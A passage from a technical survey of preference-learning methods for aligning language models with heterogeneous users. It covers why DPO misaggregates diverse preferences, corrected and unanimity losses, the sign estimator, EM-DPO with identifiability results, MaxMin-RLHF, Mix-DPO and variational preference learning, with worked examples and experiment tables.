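| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. Types B and C slightly prefer it to a long summary, while type A strongly prefers the long one, and the logistic function compresses that larger difference. Although the Borda counts are close, the policy that maximises average reward is very different from DPO's. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that is equally likely to write each of the three lengths, the first writes a medium summary less than 2% of the time and DPO's does so 36% of the time.

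Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity. Someone who cared most about the worst-off type might disagree, because if we take the zeros in the table literally, the medium summary gives every type at least 1, while either extreme gives two types 0.

To see whether real opinions behave like this, they analysed 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They used political leaning as the type and inferred each group's reward for an answer from the share of the group that chose it. In 306 questions (20%), a different way of sampling the answers would change the Borda ranking, and in 136 it would change the top answer. In half the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough.

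In one survey question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was no group's favourite, while the average reward ranked "not at all likely" first, which was the top answer among Republicans. Shirali and colleagues found few such discrepancies. The two methods gave the same ranking for most questions, possibly because the groups had answered so similarly. The analysis also treats all disagreement within a political group as noise, so it could miss conflicts unrelated to party.

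### What anonymous comparisons can't determine

Changing the loss can't solve the problem as long as the comparisons are anonymous. The earlier example with responses d and e showed this for people who always choose the response they value more, and the same is true under Bradley-Terry. Suppose a quarter of users choose A over B 98% of the time and the rest choose A 34% of the time. A wins half the comparisons, and the average reward gap is 0.48 in A's favour. Swapping the names of the two responses gives a second population. A still wins half the comparisons there, so the pooled data are identical, but the average gap is 0.48 in B's favour.

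Shirali and colleagues prove the impossibility for any choice model in which probabilities vary continuously with rewards. In one proof, they multiply everyone's rewards by 100, then add indifferent users until the original users make up 1% of the total. The average reward is unchanged, but 99% of the comparisons now come from users who choose at random. As the multiplier and the share of indifferent users grow, the data approach pure noise whatever the true ranking is. Therefore, no number of comparisons fixed in advance can guarantee a ranking better than chance.

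### A correction from linked comparisons

The error in DPO comes from the curvature of the logistic function, which suggests approximating the curve more closely. Write $\bar\Delta$ for the average gap and expand $\sigma(\Delta_z)$ around it:

$$\sigma(\Delta_z) \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \sigma'(\bar\Delta)(\Delta_z - \bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma''(\bar\Delta)(\Delta_z - \bar\Delta)^2$$

When we average over types, the middle term vanishes and the last becomes a variance:

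$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(\Delta_z)\big] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V, \qquad V = \mathrm{Var}_z[\Delta_z]$$

DPO keeps only the first term on the right. First-order corrected DPO keeps both, with $h_\pi$ in place of $\bar\Delta$, and maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices, as DPO does. When the gap is positive, $\sigma''$ is negative, so disagreement pulls the expected win rate towards 50%. The corrected model can therefore fit a modest win rate with a large average gap combined with disagreement.

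No method that minimises a sum of losses over comparisons can estimate the variance $V$ from anonymous data either, because the expected loss depends on the users only through the pooled win rate. But the developer can estimate $V$ with very little extra information, by collecting comparisons in pairs and having the same person label both comparisons in each pair.

From these, the developer trains a model to predict the probability that one annotator makes two given choices. Let $p_z = \sigma(\Delta_z)$ be the probability that type $z$ picks $y_1$. Asked about the same comparison twice, this model estimates $J_1 = \mathbb{E}_z[p_z^2]$, the probability of picking $y_1$ both times, and $J_2 = \mathbb{E}_z[p_z(1-p_z)]$, the probability of picking $y_1$ and then $y_2$. Their sum is $\mathbb{E}_z[p_z]$, so the variance of $p_z$ across types is $J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2$. Near the average gap, a small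 change in $\Delta_z$ changes $p_z$ by $\sigma'(\bar\Delta)$ times as much, which gives

$$V \approx \frac{J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

Nobody has to answer the same question twice. The model learns from each person's answers to different questions and extrapolates to the case where a question is repeated, which could introduce errors.

In the earlier example, half the users gave responses a, b and c rewards of 4, 2 and 0 and the other half were indifferent, so the true average gap is 1 between a and b and 2 between a and c. DPO would infer gaps of 0.80 and 1.05 from the pooled win rates. With exact values of $J_1$ and $J_2$, the correction raises these to 1.01 and 1.56. The second estimate is still well below 2 because the two types differ too much in their reward gaps between a and c for the expansion to be a good approximation.

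Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small simulation with 40 prompts and 40 responses arranged on a circle. There were three types of user, who preferred responses at offsets of −10, 0 and +10 from the prompt, respectively. The policy with the highest average reward favours the two outer offsets, but DPO favoured the middle one. The corrected version favoured the outer offsets, and more strongly when they multiplied the correction by more than the theory's recommended factor of 1. They did not test the correction on a language model.

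### Learning only from unanimous pairs

With much richer data, a developer can reach the average reward exactly. Suppose there are $k$ equally common types and someone of every type labels every pair. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that type $z$ picks $y_1$ are $e^{\Delta_z}$. The odds that all types pick $y_1$ rather than all picking $y_2$ are the product of these, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

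$$\frac{P(\text{all pick } y_1)}{P(\text{all pick } y_2)} = \prod_z e^{\Delta_z} = e^{k\bar\Delta}$$

So among unanimous pairs, $y_1$ wins with probability $\sigma(k\bar\Delta)$. Shirali and colleagues propose a loss equal to $-\log\sigma(k h_\pi)$ when everyone picks $y_1$, $-\log\sigma(-k h_\pi)$ when everyone picks $y_2$, and zero when the types disagree. Given enough data, the policy that minimises this loss also maximises average reward under the usual KL penalty.

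However, this approach can discard most of the data. In the first example above, types A and B have gaps of +5 and −6 between $y_1$ and $y_2$, so they agree only about 0.9% of the time, and the other 99.1% of labelled pairs are unused. When they do agree, they pick $y_2$ in 73% of cases, which correctly implies an average gap of 0.5 in its favour.

Shirali and colleagues consider losses that depend on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. They prove that, with four or more types of annotator, any such loss that reliably finds the right policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. To use those pairs, they suggest giving up direct optimisation. A developer who knows the annotators' types can train a reward model for each type, average the rewards, relabel the data using the average and then run ordinary DPO. This uses all the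 data, but the developer has to train and store a model for every type.

The unanimity loss was tested on Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, using about 161,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. There were three types of simulated user: one preferred long texts, one medium and one short, with length measured over the prompt and response together. The trained model was scored on how often it ranked a test pair in the same order as the average reward.

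| Trained model | Standard loss, one random type per pair | Unanimity loss |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 67.4% | 71.7% |
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |

These are averages over five runs. The unanimity loss did better in every run, though the gain for policies ranged from 1.0 to 8.7 points. The simulation's design favours the unanimity loss, because it repeatedly drew fresh choices from all three types until they agreed. Every pair therefore ended up with a usable label, and the experiment avoided the drawback that the theorem describes. With real annotators, a developer would have to discard most contested pairs or buy many more labels. Preferences about length are also unusually easy for a model to learn.

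### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues try to recover the average from anonymous data after all, by assuming something about how people differ. Their sign estimator changes only the loss of the reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sign}}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Minimising this means minimising the share of comparisons in which the losing response has the higher reward. The size of the gap between the two rewards no longer matters. Farias (2026), in *Preference Modeling for LLM Alignment under Heterogeneity*, describes the method as a reuse of the maximum score estimator, which the economist Charles Manski devised for choice data.

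The assumption is symmetry, which means that any deviation of a user's utilities from the average is as common as the opposite deviation. Gaussian distributions of tastes, the standard choice in economics, satisfy this. Under symmetry, two responses with the same average utility each win half the comparisons, because every user who leans one way has a counterpart who leans equally far the other way. Raising one response's average then lifts its win rate above half. The majority therefore always prefers the response with the higher average utility, so a reward model that matches the majority preference on every pair ranks responses by average utility.

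Pooled training doesn't achieve this even when symmetry holds. Aouad and colleagues consider utilities that are linear in a response's features, with a weight vector for each user. If feature differences between responses follow a Gaussian distribution, pooled training recovers an average of the users' vectors, each weighted in proportion to the average variance of that user's choices. People with firm preferences choose predictably, so they count for less. Suppose two equally common users have weight vectors $(2,-1)$ and $(0,1)$ on two independent features of equal variance. The simple average of their vectors is $(1,0)$, but the second user chooses less predictably and gets more influence, so the pooled estimate points 13 degrees away from that average.

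In this linear setting, Aouad and colleagues prove that the sign estimator converges to the direction of the average vector. Its error shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$ for $n$ comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. The proof requires feature differences that vary continuously and include very small ones. The vector's length remains unknown, but it only scales the rewards, and the developer can compensate by adjusting $\beta$. For nonlinear utilities, the guarantee covers only the ranking, which in general isn't enough to determine the best policy under a KL penalty.

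The sign function has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot optimise it directly. Aouad and colleagues replace it with $2\sigma(\lambda t) - 1$ and change $\lambda$ during training. Apart from constants, the smoothed loss is $-\sigma$, whereas the standard loss is $-\log\sigma$. The logarithm gives confidently wrong predictions a very large loss, and without it the loss is bounded. Other common substitutes for the sign function are unsuitable. The logistic loss, for example, just recovers the standard method.

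Aouad and colleagues' main experiment used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 interview questions. Given a summary of each person's answers, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely that person was to prefer each response in 43,834 pairs. The researchers used these estimates to fit a utility vector for each simulated person, and treated the average of the vectors as the ground truth.

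| | Standard loss | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the average vector | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked against the average | 12% | 8% |

The simulation did not impose symmetry on these people, so the gain doesn't depend on exact symmetry. Increasing the variance of people's utilities twelvefold raised the error rates to 18% and 11%. The sign estimator also beat a method that uses annotators' identities to sort them into two, three or five groups. However, a language model supplied all the preferences, and the simulated people were fairly alike, differing by 10 percentage points on average in how likely they were to prefer a given response. The ICML 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, where the method again predicted preferences more accurately than the standard loss.

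### When the majority and the average disagree

The sign estimator is much easier to adopt than first-order corrected DPO because it needs neither linked comparisons nor a second model. It also fixes the first example of Shirali and colleagues. The majority prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ and both to $y_3$, so the estimator ranks $y_2$ first however often $y_3$ appears. Corrected DPO, however, estimates the size of the average gap as well as its sign and doesn't require symmetry, but its approximation needs the types to be fairly close together.

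Both methods struggle when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. The sign estimator would rank the medium summary first, because 50.3% of annotators choose it over either alternative. In the college example, it would favour the response preferred by the 80% who don't need financial aid. The correction accounts for how widely preferences are spread, but not for which side has the stronger ones. In the earlier example, a quarter of users choose A 98% of the time and the rest choose it 34% of the time. In both that population and its mirror image, A wins half the comparisons, and an annotator asked twice picks A both times with probability 33%. $J_1$ and $J_2$ are therefore the same in both, so the correction can't identify which response has the higher average reward.

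A third answer from the same annotator would distinguish the two populations, since the probability of picking A three times is 26% in the first and 22% in the second. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues instead propose keeping the annotators anonymous and recording how long each choice takes. They model a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold, so a strong preference tends to produce a quick answer. Under that model, response times are enough to identify the population's average preference.

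## EM-DPO and the sorting of users into unobserved types

If users fall into a few types and a developer can serve them different policies, the developer can train one policy for each type instead of averaging rewards across users. If the types are recorded in the data, the developer can run DPO separately for each type. EM-DPO, a method from Chidambaram and colleagues, handles unrecorded types by estimating each user's type from their choices while it trains the policies.

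### Expectation-maximisation

To train a policy for a type, the developer needs to know which users belong to it, but working that out requires a model of how users of that type choose. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a statistical algorithm from the 1970s, starts from a rough guess and alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current models to compute the probability that each user belongs to each type. The M-step refits each type's model, weighting each user's choices by the probability that the user belongs to that type.

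Suppose half of all users choose A over B 88% of the time, the other half do so 12% of the time, and each user makes three choices between A and B. A developer who knows neither rate starts by guessing that two equally common types choose A 60% and 40% of the time. Under this guess, a user who chose A all three times has a 77% chance of belonging to the type that favours A, and a user who chose A twice has a 60% chance. The developer then re-estimates each type's rate, weighting users by their probability of belonging to that type. This raises the estimate for the type that favours A from 60% to 70%. Further rounds raise it to 81%, 87% and then 88%, the true rate.

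To see why the rounds don't make things worse, take one user and let $p_k$ be the probability of all their choices under type $k$, and $\eta_k$ the share of users who belong to that type. Because the logarithm is concave, any probabilities $\gamma_k$ that sum to 1 satisfy

$$\log \sum_k \eta_k\, p_k \;\ge\; \sum_k \gamma_k \log \frac{\eta_k\, p_k}{\gamma_k}$$

The left side is the log-likelihood that the developer wants to maximise. The E-step sets each $\gamma_k$ to the probability of type $k$ given the user's choices, which makes the two sides equal. The M-step then changes the models and the shares to raise the right side, and the left side must rise at least as much. But EM can settle on a poor solution. If the developer had guessed 50% for both types, every user would have been equally likely to belong to either, and refitting would have returned 50% every time.

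### The two steps in EM-DPO

In EM-DPO, the model of each type is a policy $\pi_k$, whose implicit reward $s_{\pi_k}$ predicts how that type chooses. For user $i$ with comparisons indexed by $j$, the E-step computes

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j \sigma\big(s_{\pi_k}(x_{ij},y_{w,ij}) - s_{\pi_k}(x_{ij},y_{l,ij})\big)}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_j \sigma\big(s_{\pi_\ell}(x_{ij},y_{w,ij}) - s_{\pi_\ell}(x_{ij},y_{l,ij})\big)}$$

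Suppose a user has made three choices, which have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 under type 1 and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 under type 2. The products are 0.336 and 0.060. If the types are equally common, the user belongs to type 1 with probability $0.336/0.396$, or about 85%. If only 20% of users belonged to type 1, this probability would be 58%. Evidence builds up quickly because the probabilities multiply. If each choice favours the right type by a factor of only 1.2, then 32 choices together favour it by about 340 to 1.

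The M-step sets each share $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over users, and trains the policies to minimise

$$-\sum_i \sum_k \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \log \sigma\big(s_{\pi_k}(x_{ij},y_{w,ij}) - s_{\pi_k}(x_{ij},y_{l,ij})\big)$$

This is the DPO loss with a weight on each user. The user above contributes to both policies, with weight 0.85 for type 1 and 0.15 for type 2. With a single type, every weight is 1 and the method reduces to ordinary DPO.

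The formulas assume that the prompts a user sees don't depend on the user's type. They extend to choices among three or more responses, where the probability of choosing $y_w$ becomes $e^{s_{\pi_k}(x,y_w)}$ divided by the sum of the same expression over all the responses offered. For a new user, the developer can run only the E-step on a context set and serve the policy of the most likely type.

### What one comparison per user can't show

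Chidambaram and colleagues study whether EM-DPO could find the right types with unlimited data. They consider rewards that are weighted sums of a response's features, with a weight vector $\theta$ for each user, and aim to identify the distribution of $\theta$ across the population.

One binary comparison per user isn't enough to identify the types. Since $\sigma(t) + \sigma(-t) = 1$, an even mix of users with weights $\theta$ and $-\theta$ produces the same choice rates on every pair of responses as users who are all indifferent. In the example with A and B, suppose each user had made only one choice. Those who chose A would have a 60% chance of belonging to the type that favours A, and refitting would again put that type's rate of choosing A at 60%. If the developer had guessed 90% and 10% instead, refitting would have returned those figures, so the result only reflects the developer's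 guess.

Uneven mixes have the same problem. If 60% of users have weights $\theta$ and 40% have $-\theta$, every pooled win rate is the same as in a population where 20% have weights $\theta$ and 80% are indifferent. With one comparison per user, the data show only how far each set of weights outnumbers its opposite.

### What a third response adds

Now suppose each user picks a favourite from three responses. One type assigns the responses utilities of 2, 0 and −2, and an equally common type assigns the reverse. Both types choose the middle response about 12% of the time, and each of the other two gets 44% of the choices overall. Indifferent users would choose each response 33% of the time, so one choice per user now distinguishes a population of these two types from an indifferent one.

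This example is a case of a theorem from economics, which Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved for choices between products. A series expansion shows why the third option matters. Let $t$ be a user's reward for one response minus their reward for each of its rivals, which we take to be equal. Averaged over users, the probability of choosing that response is

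$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\mathbb{E}[t] - \tfrac1{48}\mathbb{E}[t^3] + \dots \quad\text{(one rival)}$$

$$\tfrac13 + \tfrac29\mathbb{E}[t] + \tfrac1{27}\mathbb{E}[t^2] + \dots \quad\text{(two rivals)}$$

With one rival, all the even powers drop out, so the spread of people's tastes leaves no trace. With two rivals, every power of $t$ appears. By varying the features of the responses, a researcher can recover all the moments of the distribution of $\theta$ (its mean, its variance and so on). As Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem, it has four conditions:

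- Users choose among at least three responses.
- The responses' feature vectors take all values in some region around zero, so that responses can differ slightly in any direction.
- The features of the responses a user sees are independent of that user's weights.
- The moments $m_l = \mathbb{E}\big[\|\theta\|^l\big]$ are finite and satisfy $\sum_l m_l^{-1/l} = \infty$. This is the Carleman condition, which keeps the moments from growing too fast and ensures that they determine the distribution. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy it, but the lognormal doesn't.

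The distribution of $\theta$ is then identified without any assumption about its shape. Training data for language models fit these conditions only loosely. Chatbot users write their own prompts, so what they see depends on what they want. The theorem also assumes that the features are known and that the reward is linear in them, whereas EM-DPO trains whole language models. Chidambaram and colleagues leave nonlinear rewards as an open question. The signal can also be weak. If half the users have $t = 0.5$ and half have $t = -0.5$, together they choose the response 34.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for indifferent users.

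### Whether three options are necessary

The paper's title refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences", meaning choices among three responses. "Necessity" is too strong if the developer can link two comparisons to the same user. In the earlier example with reward gaps of +2 and −2, a user asked twice picks A both times with probability 0.395, compared with 0.25 for an indifferent user. Two binary choices from the same user can therefore distinguish this mix from indifference without a third option. The variance estimate in first-order corrected DPO uses the same fact.

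Two linked choices per user don't identify every distribution. Telling apart the two mirror-image populations described earlier took a third. In general, $m$ choices by each user between the same two responses reveal the first $m$ moments of the users' choice probabilities. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) is about how many such repeats are needed to rank options by average utility.

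Chidambaram and colleagues do consider users who make many binary choices, and prove that such a user's weights can be calculated exactly if the comparisons vary in as many independent directions as there are features. But they argue that a realistic reward model has too many features for this to be practical. The proof also assumes that the user's exact choice probabilities are known, and these can't be determined from a single answer to each question. However, recovering every individual's weights is much harder than sorting people into a few types.

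With only two types, even unlinked binary comparisons are usually enough to identify the types. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that with at least five responses, the pooled win rates determine each type's rewards and its share of users, except in a set of cases with measure zero. Counting equations and unknowns suggests why five is the threshold. Four responses give six win rates, but there are seven unknowns: three reward differences for each type and one share. Five responses give ten win rates for nine unknowns.

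An even mix of opposite types is one of the exceptions. Populations close to an exception produce almost the same win rates as very different populations, so a developer would need a lot of data to tell them apart. The theorem doesn't cover three or more types. It doesn't conflict with Shirali and colleagues' impossibility result for anonymous comparisons, because that result concerns guarantees that must hold for every possible population, with any number of types. Kim and colleagues assume no model of how each group chooses, so they can only bound the groups' sizes. The share of people who prefer a given response to all others can't exceed that response's lowest win rate against any rival.

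### The personality experiment

Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users who each made one choice, to test the value of a third option. The responses were short phrases from a personality inventory, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five traits. Personalities P1 and P2 had exactly opposite weights on the traits, and each made up 30% of users. The other 40% had personality P3, with weights on two different traits. The policies started from Mistral 7B, a small open language model.

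The table gives each method's accuracy in predicting which phrase a user prefers, then its reward margin, the average gap in implicit reward between the preferred phrase and the other. "Clustered DPO" groups users by the text they chose, using a standard clustering algorithm (K-means), then trains a policy on each group. "True types" means DPO trained separately on large amounts of data from each personality.

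| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True types | 76.0% (0.98) | 77.3% (1.23) | 71.0% (0.70) |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% (0.15) | 58.4% (0.42) | 63.4% (0.73) |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% (0.12) | 55.0% (0.13) | 65.1% (0.59) |
| Clustered DPO, three options | 56.0% (0.25) | 56.2% (0.26) | 59.1% (0.69) |
| Clustered DPO, two options | 54.4% (0.22) | 54.7% (0.22) | 58.4% (0.55) |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% (0.03) | 51.2% (0.02) | 66.6% (0.23) |

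EM-DPO was more accurate with three options than with two for P1 and P2, the opposed personalities, but less accurate for P3. A choice among three phrases carries more information than a choice between two, which would help any method. But clustered DPO gained only about 1.5 points on P1 and P2 from the third option, while EM-DPO gained 6.9 and 3.4, so identifiability probably accounts for part of the improvement. EM-DPO with three options was still 18 to 19 points below training with the true types on P1 and P2. The theorem concerns the distribution of types given unlimited data, and one choice is weak evidence of a particular user's type.

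### The opinion experiment

The other test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with each country's distribution of answers. Chidambaram and colleagues created 1,500 training users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each with 32 binary comparisons. For each comparison, they drew the preferred answer from the distribution for the user's country and picked another answer at random as the rejected one.

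| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True types | 70.3% (0.73) | 74.0% (1.30) | 73.8% (1.23) | 77.9% (1.18) |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% (0.85) | 71.5% (1.47) | 74.7% (1.56) | 76.7% (1.62) |
| Clustered DPO | 70.2% (0.75) | 71.8% (1.23) | 74.7% (1.31) | 76.5% (1.16) |
| Ordinary DPO | 68.1% (0.61) | 73.2% (1.14) | 75.4% (1.19) | 75.4% (1.19) |

EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. Its average accuracy over the four countries was half a point higher. Even training on the true countries beat ordinary DPO by only one point on average, so there was little to gain.

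EM-DPO looks much better on reward margins, which are 29% to 39% larger than ordinary DPO's and also larger than those from training on the true countries. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found structure within countries that the country labels don't capture. But a larger margin can also mean that a policy is more confident without being right more often, and EM-DPO's margins may be larger simply because its five rounds trained the policies for longer.

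In both experiments, the evaluation gives each group whichever policy has the highest average margin on that group's test data. A method with more policies therefore has more chances to do well, and EM-DPO had four, while the appendix describes clustered DPO as using two groups. The evaluation also doesn't test whether the system could choose the right policy for a user from a few of that user's own choices, which would matter in deployment.

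### Combining the policies by regret

For a developer who must deploy a single policy after all, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the policies for the separate types by minimising the largest regret of any type (min-max regret). The policies themselves provide the rewards, so a type's regret under a policy $\pi$ is

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k}\big[s_{\pi_k}(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[s_{\pi_k}(x,y)\big]$$

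The regret for type $k$ measures how much worse that type does with responses from $\pi$ than with responses from its own policy. The algorithm alternates between putting more weight on types with high regret and training $\pi$, with a KL penalty, to reduce the weighted regret.

A version that uses less compute trains no new policy and instead picks one of the existing policies at random for each response, with probabilities chosen in advance. Suppose type A has a regret of 4 under type B's policy, type B has a regret of 6 under type A's policy, and each has none under its own. Using each policy half the time gives type A a regret of 2 and type B a regret of 3. Using A's policy 40% of the time and B's 60% gives both types a regret of 2.4, the lowest maximum that any mix of the two policies can achieve.

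In the experiments, Chidambaram and colleagues trained a new policy with a less expensive variant of the full algorithm. These are its regrets for the four types that EM-DPO inferred, with negative values set to zero:

| Data | Policy | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Min-max regret | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Opinion | Ordinary DPO | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 | 3.18 |
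| Opinion | Equal mix of policies | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 | 3.54 |
| Personality | Min-max regret | 0 | 3.44 | 0 | 1.74 | 3.44 |
| Personality | Ordinary DPO | 0 | 4.14 | 0 | 1.46 | 4.14 |
| Personality | Equal mix of policies | 5.98 | 6.26 | 4.44 | 4.80 | 6.26 |

The largest regret was 46% lower than with ordinary DPO on the opinion data and 17% lower on the personality data. Regret can be negative because each type's own policy maximises reward minus a KL penalty, so a policy that differs more from the reference policy can achieve a higher raw reward.

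These figures depend on how accurately EM-DPO infers the types. The personality data had three real types, but EM-DPO inferred four, so at least one of the groups that the aggregation protects doesn't correspond to a distinct personality. Because min-max regret ignores group size, a small cluster produced by noise can influence the final policy as much as a real group of users.

### Hard assignment in MaxMin-RLHF

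The earlier *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts users in much the same way, but with reward models instead of policies. It assigns each user entirely to the type whose reward model makes that user's choices most probable, then refits each reward model on the users assigned to it. In the earlier example, the user with an 85% chance of belonging to type 1 would be treated as certain to belong to it.

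Hard assignment makes little difference when each user makes many comparisons, but with few comparisons it can create types that don't exist. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B and chooses between them twice. Hard assignment into two types can put everyone who chose A twice in one group, everyone who chose B twice in the other, and split the rest evenly. The estimated rates of choosing A are then 75% and 25%, and repeating the assignment doesn't change them. EM with probabilistic assignment would keep moving both rates towards the correct 50%.

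After learning the reward models, Chakraborty and colleagues train one policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off type. At each step, they find the type with the lowest average reward under the current policy and update the policy to raise that reward. The problem with arbitrary constants described earlier affects this objective but not regret.

The larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate pairs of user groups with different preferences, with 30 training users in each group. After the fourth round, the algorithm had placed every user in the right group. In the same kind of data, when one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model was 71.6% accurate for the majority and 42.0% accurate for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

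They then trained policies from Tulu2-7B, another small open model, and had GPT-4 judge them against the original model by each group's preferences. On one pair of groups, the max-min policy won 57.5% of the time for one group and 60.0% for the other. A policy trained on a single reward won 56.0% and 52.0% when the groups were equal in size, and 55.1% and 45.1% when one outnumbered the other ten to one. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so the standard error of each win rate is around seven points. The gap for the outnumbered group is large enough to take seriously, but most of the gaps between the max-min policy and the single-reward policy trained on equal groups are too small.

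### Sorting comparisons instead of users

*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) also combines EM with DPO, but computes the type probabilities separately for each comparison. For the user whose three choices had probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 under type 1 and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 under type 2, this gives type 1 a probability of 73%, 64% and 55% on the three comparisons, instead of 85% from all three together. The method never combines the evidence from one person's choices, so it has the same identifiability problem as with one comparison per user, even when the data contain user IDs.

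That makes it better suited to differences between tasks or criteria than to differences between people. In Mix-DPO, each type has the same share for every prompt. In MoE-DPO (for "mixture of experts"), a small network predicts the shares from the prompt, and a developer could also give it information about the user. Bohne and colleagues tested both methods with GPT-2, an old and very small language model, but did not test MoE-DPO with user information.

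For Mix-DPO, they used film reviews and preferences based on three criteria: positive sentiment, informativeness and grammar.

| Method | Sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| Mix-DPO, shared model | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
| Shared model, fixed equal shares | 0.646 | 0.318 | 0.239 |
| Mix-DPO, separate models | 0.664 | 0.350 | 0.465 |

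Mix-DPO improved sentiment and grammar but reduced informativeness. Learning the three components' shares worked only slightly better than fixing them at one third each. Bohne and colleagues report a clear separation between the components, but the average type probabilities for the matching criteria ended at about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, barely different from the shares' starting value of one third. The components did produce different reviews. For example, one scored 0.720 on sentiment, while the others scored 0.616 and 0.632.

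The MoE-DPO test mixed film and book reviews. The sentiment score rose from 0.603 to 0.639 for films and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. Because the goal was positive sentiment for both, the test shows that separate components help with different subjects but doesn't show that they resolve a conflict between users.

### How many types, and at what cost

The shared model is the most useful part of this work for EM-DPO, whose memory use grows in proportion to the number of types. Four copies of a seven-billion-parameter model take up about 56 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. In the shared version of Mix-DPO, each type has its own final layer but shares the rest of the network. The types specialise somewhat less as a result, which may be why the separate models scored so much higher on grammar.

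Training time grows with the number of types at least as fast as memory does, and may grow faster if more types need more rounds to converge. One run of DPO took Chidambaram and colleagues about 15 minutes on eight high-end GPUs. If every round retrains every policy, training four types for five rounds would take about five hours.

The developer also has to choose the number of types. Chidambaram and colleagues trained with different numbers and compared the results on validation data from each group. Accuracy showed no trend, but reward margins either peaked at four types or rose only slightly beyond that, so they used four in both experiments, although one had four groups (countries) and the other had three (personalities). Reward margins are an awkward guide because giving each group its best policy favours larger numbers of policies.

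If EM-DPO's policies started out identical, with equal weights on every user, they would stay identical, for the same reason that EM stalls when both types start at 50%. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start with groups from K-means clustering, but warn that EM is sensitive to this choice and may stop at a poor solution. They suggest demographic data or a language model's judgments as other starting points. Statisticians usually guard against poor solutions by running EM from several starts and keeping the result with the highest likelihood, but this multiplies the training compute.

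Even well-chosen types may only roughly approximate real preferences, which Chidambaram and colleagues expect to lie on a continuum. Types are easy to interpret and need less data than a full distribution, but their number grows quickly when preferences vary independently. Ten independent yes-or-no preferences, such as short or long answers and formal or casual language, produce 1,024 types, and EM-DPO would need a policy for each. A vector of ten continuous weights could describe each user instead.

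## Variational preference learning and the probabilistic user vector

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning (VPL), an influential method that describes each user by a continuous vector. VPL trains a reward model that takes the user vector $z$ as an extra input, and a second network that estimates $z$ from the user's context set. The estimate is a probability distribution, so it shows how uncertain $z$ remains after a few comparisons.

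### Why the average over vectors is intractable

As before, the likelihood of all of one user's choices is an average over the unknown $z$. Let $P_j(z)$ be the probability of the user's $j$th choice given $z$, and let the prior $p(z)$ be the distribution of vectors assumed before seeing any choices. Then

$$P(\text{all choices}) = \int p(z) \prod_j P_j(z)\, dz$$

With two user types, the integral would be a sum of two terms. But the vectors in the language-model experiments have 512 or 1,024 coordinates, and a grid with only ten values for each of 512 coordinates would have $10^{512}$ points. The integral also has no closed form, because a neural network computes the rewards. Averaging over randomly drawn vectors is possible in principle, but with the ten yes-or-no preferences of the earlier example, only about one vector in 1,024 would fit a given user.

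### The encoder and the evidence lower bound

VPL avoids this search by training an encoder network that takes the context set $C$ as input and outputs a mean $m$ and a variance $v$ for each coordinate of the vector. These define a Gaussian distribution, $q(z \mid C)$, which approximates the distribution of $z$ given the user's choices. The encoder learns a general rule for going from choices to vectors, so it can process a new user's choices in a single pass. The E-step in EM-DPO instead calculates the probability of each type separately for every user.

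The encoder and the reward model train together by maximising the right side of this inequality, called the evidence lower bound:

$$\log P(\text{all choices}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\Big[\sum_j \log P_j(z)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

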